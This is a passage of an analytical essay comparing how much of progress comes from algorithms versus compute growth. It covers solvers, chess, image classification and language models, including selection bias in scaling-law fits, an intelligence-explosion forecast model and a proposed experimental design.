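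This is a bias rather than random noise, so collecting more models wouldn't remove it. The resampling intervals don't account for it either, because every resample is drawn from models that reflect the same laboratories' choices.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He invented the losses, so he knew the true rate of progress was 45% a year. He then varied the correlation between the size of a model's dataset and the quality of its algorithms relative to the trend.

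| Correlation | Estimated yearly progress | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (true value) | 45% | 18 months |
| +0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

The doubling times treat the percentages as continuously compounded rates. If laboratories with better algorithms tended to use less data, the true doubling time could be 18 months when the published one is 8 or 9.

Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on how much he let algorithms vary between laboratories. He set the standard deviation of this variation to half the average progress since the starting year. That isn't obviously too large. Mertens and colleagues report a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models, which implies a similar spread if the average simulated model came about six years after the starting year.

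Whitfill also makes a first-pass estimate of the bias in the real data. In controlled experiments, where researchers keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data, b is about 0.37 rather than 0.04. Since the rate of progress is a / b, the higher exponent would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold, and that the doubling time is more than six years. Whitfill stresses that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

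His own equations suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. Selection changes how the fit divides M between algorithms and data, but not M itself. In the simplified model, with an exponent of 0.37, dataset growth of only about 28% a year would explain the entire fall in loss. Any faster growth would imply that algorithms had got worse, which contradicts his assumption that they improved.

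The exponents also come from different formulas. The experimental value of 0.37 applies to the part of the loss above a floor. Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero, which tends to give a lower exponent. Kaplan and colleagues, who also assumed no floor, found a compute exponent of 0.048 in controlled experiments, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.05. Ho and colleagues themselves attribute the discrepancy to the range of compute in their data, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

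The ninefold figure is therefore a poor estimate of the bias, but even a much smaller bias would matter. In the simplified example, correcting b from 0.04 to 0.05 halves the estimated rate of progress.

Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find an event that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without affecting its algorithms, such as an unexpected delay in a chip delivery.

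### When a shared bias cancels

If the same bias affected vision and language, it might seem to cancel when we compare them. In general it doesn't, because its size also depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose a study's estimate of the exponent is k times the true one. If r is the true rate of algorithmic progress and g is the growth rate of compute, the estimated rate is

(r + g) / k − g

Suppose algorithms double effective compute every 12 months in two fields, while physical compute grows threefold a year in one and twelvefold in the other. These growth rates roughly reproduce the published shares for vision and language. If both studies underestimate the exponent by a fifth, so that k is 0.8, the estimated doubling times are 7.3 and 5.6 months. Algorithms in the second field then appear to improve 30% faster, although the true rate of algorithmic progress and the relative error in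 the exponent are the same in both fields.

Opposite biases distort the comparison more. If k is 1.2 in the first field and 0.8 in the second, the estimated doubling times are 21 and 5.6 months. The bias cancels completely only if k, r and g are the same in both fields. Nobody has measured k in vision or language.

This selection bias can't cancel out when solvers are compared with language or vision models. Researchers who time old and new solvers on the same machine choose how much compute each one gets, so the bias affects only the language or vision estimates.

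### How much the rate matters to a forecast

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how strongly one forecast depends on the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, AI systems must take over research tasks quickly enough, and the research they produce per unit of compute must grow faster than the research effort that went into improving it.

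The second condition is close to the borderline. Tadepalli's central estimates are continuously compounded growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort. Their ratio is 1.07, against a threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

He simulated the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, though he says this is not the probability that one will happen. It occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together.

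Tadepalli notes that estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude. His central value is a weighted average of four.

| What the estimate measures | Rate a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic part of the fall in the price of running language models | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
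| Scale-independent part of the gains in training language models | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The first three rates differ by less than 30%, well within the uncertainty of each. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, leaves out the innovations whose benefit grows with scale, which account for most of the total progress that group estimates.

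Tadepalli's simulations mostly use rates between 0.42 and 2.02, so they give almost no weight to a value as low as 0.09. At that rate, the ratio of efficiency growth to research effort would be about 0.1 and the model would produce no explosion. The low value still deserves some weight because the model holds compute fixed. Part of the measured progress came from using existing methods at larger scales, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

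## The shares recomputed under one convention

Several published studies give enough numbers to recompute algorithms' share of progress under one convention. The convention requires five choices, each of which avoids a problem in some of the published shares.

Algorithmic progress should be measured as the compute saved in reaching a fixed score, because that saving doesn't change when someone rescales the score. The target score should lie in the middle of the old method's range, where researchers have measured both methods. The choice of target can greatly change the result. In image classification, algorithms' share is 49% for a target of 70% accuracy but 92% for a target of 88%, using the halving times that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for each target and the growth in compute used below.

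The gains from algorithms and compute should cover the same stated years. Ho and colleagues give their 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023. That gain is a doubling every 7.5 months over nine years, or every 9.2 months over eleven.

A saving also needs a stated reference scale, which is the amount of compute at which it applies. The old system's compute budget is usually the safest choice, because the old method has been run at that scale.

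The summary should be the log share, which doesn't depend on the order of the changes or on the units of performance.

### Six domains that can be converted

For linear programming (LP), software became 9 times faster and hardware 20 times, so software's log share is ln 9 / (ln 9 + ln 20) = 2.20 / 5.19, or 42%. The other rows use the same formula. All the percentages come from published factors, but the SAT row also relies on an additional assumption, and the vision row uses an inferred compute figure.

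| Domain and period | Saving from algorithms | Growth in compute | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solvers, about 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% |
| MIP solvers, about 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 57% |
| SAT solvers, about 1999–2019 | Same as hardware, by assumption | Unknown | 50% |
| Chess, 1995–2016 | 50 | 1,600 | 35% |
| Image classification, 2012–2020 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 45% |
| Language modelling, 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 1,000,000 | 42% |

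New SAT solvers on an old machine solved as many problems (124) as old solvers on a new machine. If equal counts mean equal speedups, software and hardware sped up solving by the same factor, so software's share is one half regardless of the factor's size. Using problems solved instead of speedups gives a similar share. For the average solver in each team, software's Shapley share of the extra problems solved is 55%.

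The choice of old method matters more. Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. One uses DPLL, an older search method, and another uses CDCL, which learns a new rule from each contradiction. The step from DPLL to CDCL has a Shapley share of 43% when both solvers simplify the formula before searching, and 65% when neither does.

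The chess share is based on the 50-fold saving for a team trying to win the 1995 championship with modern software. The hardware figure stops in 2013, three years before the release of Stockfish 8. If hardware kept improving at the same rate until 2016, software's share falls from 35% to 31%, so about a third is a fair summary.

For vision, a nine-month doubling time gives 10.7 doublings in eight years, or a factor of about 1,600. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 operations, and the published Shapley shares imply that training the vision transformer ViT-H/14 took roughly 10,000 times as many. If that ratio is wrong by a factor of three, algorithms' share changes by only about three percentage points.

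Erdil and Besiroglu's own results provide a check that doesn't need ViT-H/14's compute. They attribute 38.3% of the gain in accuracy to algorithms that make better use of compute and 44.4% to extra compute. These algorithms therefore account for 46% of the two combined.

The language share needs no new assumptions. Ho and colleagues attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to physical compute, which matches the 58% left when algorithms account for 42%.

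Some of these rows meet the convention better than others. Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers on a modern computer, while the chess saving applies to an old computer. The vision and language figures come from fitted trends that assume the same saving at every scale.

### Why Go, weather and protein structure are missing

Converting the figures for these fields requires estimating how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Thompson and colleagues report the slope of performance against computing power across successive systems, but that slope already includes the effect of better algorithms.

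In Go, the closest thing to a measure of compute saved at a fixed score is the eightfold reduction from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero. It covers one year at one laboratory, so it can't represent decades of progress. Over longer periods, the older programs may never reach the modern score with any amount of compute, in which case the saving has no finite value.

Weather forecasting has at least three improving inputs: computers, forecasting models and observations. The European weather centre's grid spacing shrank from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Measuring the contribution of algorithms would require running the 1979 model on a finer grid with modern observations and comparing its errors with those of the current model. Thompson and colleagues do not report such a test.

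In protein structure prediction, even the growth in compute is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues give totals that imply a 29,000-fold increase between 2015 and 2021, but elsewhere in the paper they give 58,000-fold. Their data cover only five systems. For one of these, AlphaFold 1, they estimated compute as four times that of another program, and they warn that this may leave out much of AlphaFold 1's training. The only curve for a single older method, from Rosetta@home, is too flat to extend to modern scores.

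### The choice of denominator

The six converted shares lie between 35% and 57%, but this similarity is partly misleading. The solver and chess figures count only faster computers, while the vision and language figures also count larger budgets, more chips and longer training runs.

One way to make the shares comparable is to measure every algorithmic saving against hardware that doubles in speed every two years. If algorithms double effective compute every T months, their log share is 24 / (24 + T).

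| Domain | Doubling time for algorithms | Share with the study's own compute growth | Share against a two-year hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solvers | 76 months | 42% | 24% |
| MIP solvers | 43 months | 57% | 36% |
| SAT solvers, if hardware became 10 to 50 times faster | 43 to 72 months | 50% | 25% to 36% |
| Chess | 45 months | 35% | 35% |
| Image classification | 9 months | 45% | 73% |
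| Language modelling | 7.5 months | 42% | 76% |

Changing the denominator reverses the order. MIP solvers have the highest share in the first comparison but less than half the language share in the second. The gap between MIP and chess disappears because software reduced the compute needed 50-fold over about 20 years in both. Their original shares differ by 22 points only because the hardware factor is 20 for MIP and 1,600 for chess.

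In chess, counting all the computing power that developers used makes little difference. Thompson and colleagues find that it grew by 38% a year, a doubling every 26 months. They also find that the cost of the computers peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell, so later developers weren't buying ever larger machines. With that growth rate, software's share would be 37%. (Their measure is positions per second, so it includes some software improvements.)

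A single study can produce either a low or a high share in the same way. Hernandez and Brown compare a 25-fold saving in vision with 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gives algorithms a 20% share. They also compare a 44-fold saving with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law, which gives algorithms 61%.

The 76% for language is also problematic because it combines the modest growth in compute that better hardware alone would have brought with algorithmic gains that may have required much larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with only 10^16 operations, algorithms would have brought about a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law, which gives algorithms a share of 46%. This rough estimate shows that most of the rise from 42% to 76% could disappear if the saving is measured at a scale that hardware improvements alone might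 have allowed.

A three-way split avoids choosing between the denominators. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes 23 times faster over nine years. The remaining factor of about 44,000 in the millionfold growth in compute comes mostly from larger budgets, more chips and longer runs. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute, faster hardware for 13% and the remaining growth in compute for 45%. Doing the same split for solvers would require a record of how much computing people devote to these problems.

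The full growth in compute is the right denominator for a forecast that includes future spending. Growth from faster hardware alone is a better denominator for comparing algorithm research with chip development, provided that the algorithmic saving applies at the relevant scale.

### Domains against methods

The next table compares domains and methods, with each study's own measure of compute growth. Dashes mark combinations with no usable estimate.

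| Domain | Experiments at a matched score, log share | Fitted trend, log share | Share of the score gained | Variance not explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solvers | 42% | – | – | – |
| MIP solvers | 57% | – | – | – |
| SAT solvers | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Chess | 35% | – | 77% | 12% |
| Image classification | 32% | 45% | 44% | – |
| Language modelling | 34% | 42% | 19% | – |
| Go | – | – | – | 51% |
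| Weather, three days ahead | – | – | – | 6% |
| Protein structure | – | – | – | 13% |

Two entries in the first column are new. The vision figure compares the 44-fold saving found by retraining with growth in compute, assuming compute grew at the same yearly rate as it did between AlexNet and ViT-H/14. For language, Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain works out to 2.1-fold a year, and they cite 4.1-fold yearly growth in the compute of notable models. The language row relies on extrapolation from small training runs.

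The third column uses the longest step available in each field: Rebel to Stockfish 13 in chess, AlexNet to ViT-H/14 in vision, and the 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 in language. The chess figure comes from adding the hardware first, while the other three are Shapley shares. The language share, like the 22,000-fold gain, comes from the March 2024 version of Ho and colleagues' study.

Changing the method moves the chess share by up to 65 percentage points, the language share by up to 23 and the vision share by up to 13. Within a single method, the highest and lowest domain shares differ by 25 points in the first column, 3 in the second, 58 in the third and 45 in the fourth. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because a range tends to widen with more entries.

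SAT, chess, vision and language have entries in both the first and third columns, so they allow a fairer comparison. Switching between those two methods changes a domain's share by 17 points on average, while the shares of two domains under the same method differ by 20 points on average. The choice of method therefore affects the share about as much as the choice of domain does.

That result depends heavily on chess: without it, the averages are 9 points for methods and 16 for domains. Both SAT entries also come from the same tie, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the methods give the same answer. Four domains are too few to settle the question.

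### Conversion choices or real differences

The argument that estimates differ because of conversion choices is strongest for the published percentages. For the same history of chess, Thompson and colleagues' regression leaves 12% of the variation in ratings unexplained by computing power, while estimates from engine matches put software's share of the progress anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

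The method itself may also produce some of the similarity between the converted shares. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's compute-efficiency advantage over the older LSTM grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Ten times as much Transformer compute is therefore equivalent to 24 times as much LSTM compute, and algorithms account for 28% of that increase on a log scale. They would account for the same share even if nobody had invented anything since the Transformer. Faster growth in compute would raise the measured rate of algorithmic progress but leave the 28% unchanged.

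Fields with the same log share can progress at very different rates. LP solvers and language models both have a share of 42%, but the savings double every 76 months for LP solvers and every 7.5 months for language models. The shares match only because LP's measure of compute also grew slowly.

Even this difference may partly reflect the periods compared. Bixby (2012), in a review that Ho and colleagues summarise, reports that LP software became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. That is a doubling at least every 8.4 months, about as fast as language modelling. MIP solvers also improved faster in an earlier period, doubling in speed every 13 months on the benchmark that Hernandez and Brown cite. Comparing fields at the same stage of development, rather than over recent years, might therefore show a smaller difference.

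Different estimates for the same field can give similar shares. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* cites much larger gains for MIP than Koch and colleagues do, 780,000-fold from software and 570,000-fold from hardware. The larger factors largely offset each other, so the log share is 51%, close to the 57% from Koch and colleagues. The hardware estimate implies a doubling every 14 months, a much faster rate than that of the single desktop machine in Koch and colleagues' tests.

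The convention also leaves out problems that an old method can't solve. The 50-fold MIP saving covers only problems that both generations of solvers finished. Using the lower bound of 335-fold for the whole benchmark raises software's share from 57% to at least 66%. If the combined speedup were a million-fold, the upper figure in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, and hardware contributed a factor of 20, software's share would be 78%.

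### A study that could separate them

A decisive study would run old and new methods at several levels of compute in every domain. Fichte and colleagues' contest is a good starting point because it includes all four combinations of old and new solvers and machines. But with two machines, it tests each solver at only two levels of compute, and its count of solved problems doesn't give a speedup factor.

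Each domain would need at least three methods from different dates, for example 2000, 2010 and 2020 for solvers. Researchers would run each method with at least four compute budgets, spaced tenfold apart and covering the budgets of both the oldest and newest systems. They would then draw a curve for each method and find the compute savings at several scores. Comparing those savings would show whether the curves are parallel.

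Extra compute levels would be easy to add for solvers. Researchers could vary the time limit on one machine, from 9 seconds to 9,000, and record when each solver finishes. They could repeat some of the runs on older computers to check that a longer time limit has the same effect as a faster machine. Fichte and colleagues had already gathered ten computers, ranging from a 1998 Pentium II to a 2019 laptop-class processor.

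Neural networks would need more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, so repeating them with 100 times the compute would occupy 800 similar processors for three days, before any additional tuning. Their largest LSTM used about 10^17 operations, so this would extend the curve to about 10^19, still a thousandth of the 2023 compute budget in their extrapolation. The larger experiments could test scale dependence over a wider range, but they couldn't measure the whole historical gain.

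Weather researchers would run old and current forecasting models on the same observations at several compute budgets. Protein researchers would do one series of runs with a fixed set of known structures and another with a growing set, because newer methods also learn from more data. Chess and Go would need separate compute budgets for training and for choosing each move.

Researchers should put equal effort into tuning each method at each budget. Otherwise the new method may win because researchers have spent years tuning it, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect may be true of Transformers. But retuning can also distort the comparison. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open call for solvers because developers might optimise modern programs for old hardware, which would disadvantage the old programs. Researchers could publish results both with the original settings and with equal retuning.

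The study would also need at least two sets of tasks in each domain, one from when the oldest method was in use and one from when the newest was. If the savings varied as much between task sets and budgets within a domain as they did between domains, conversion choices would better explain the differences between domains. If the differences were real, the savings would stay larger in one domain across both task sets, over the same years and the same growth in compute.
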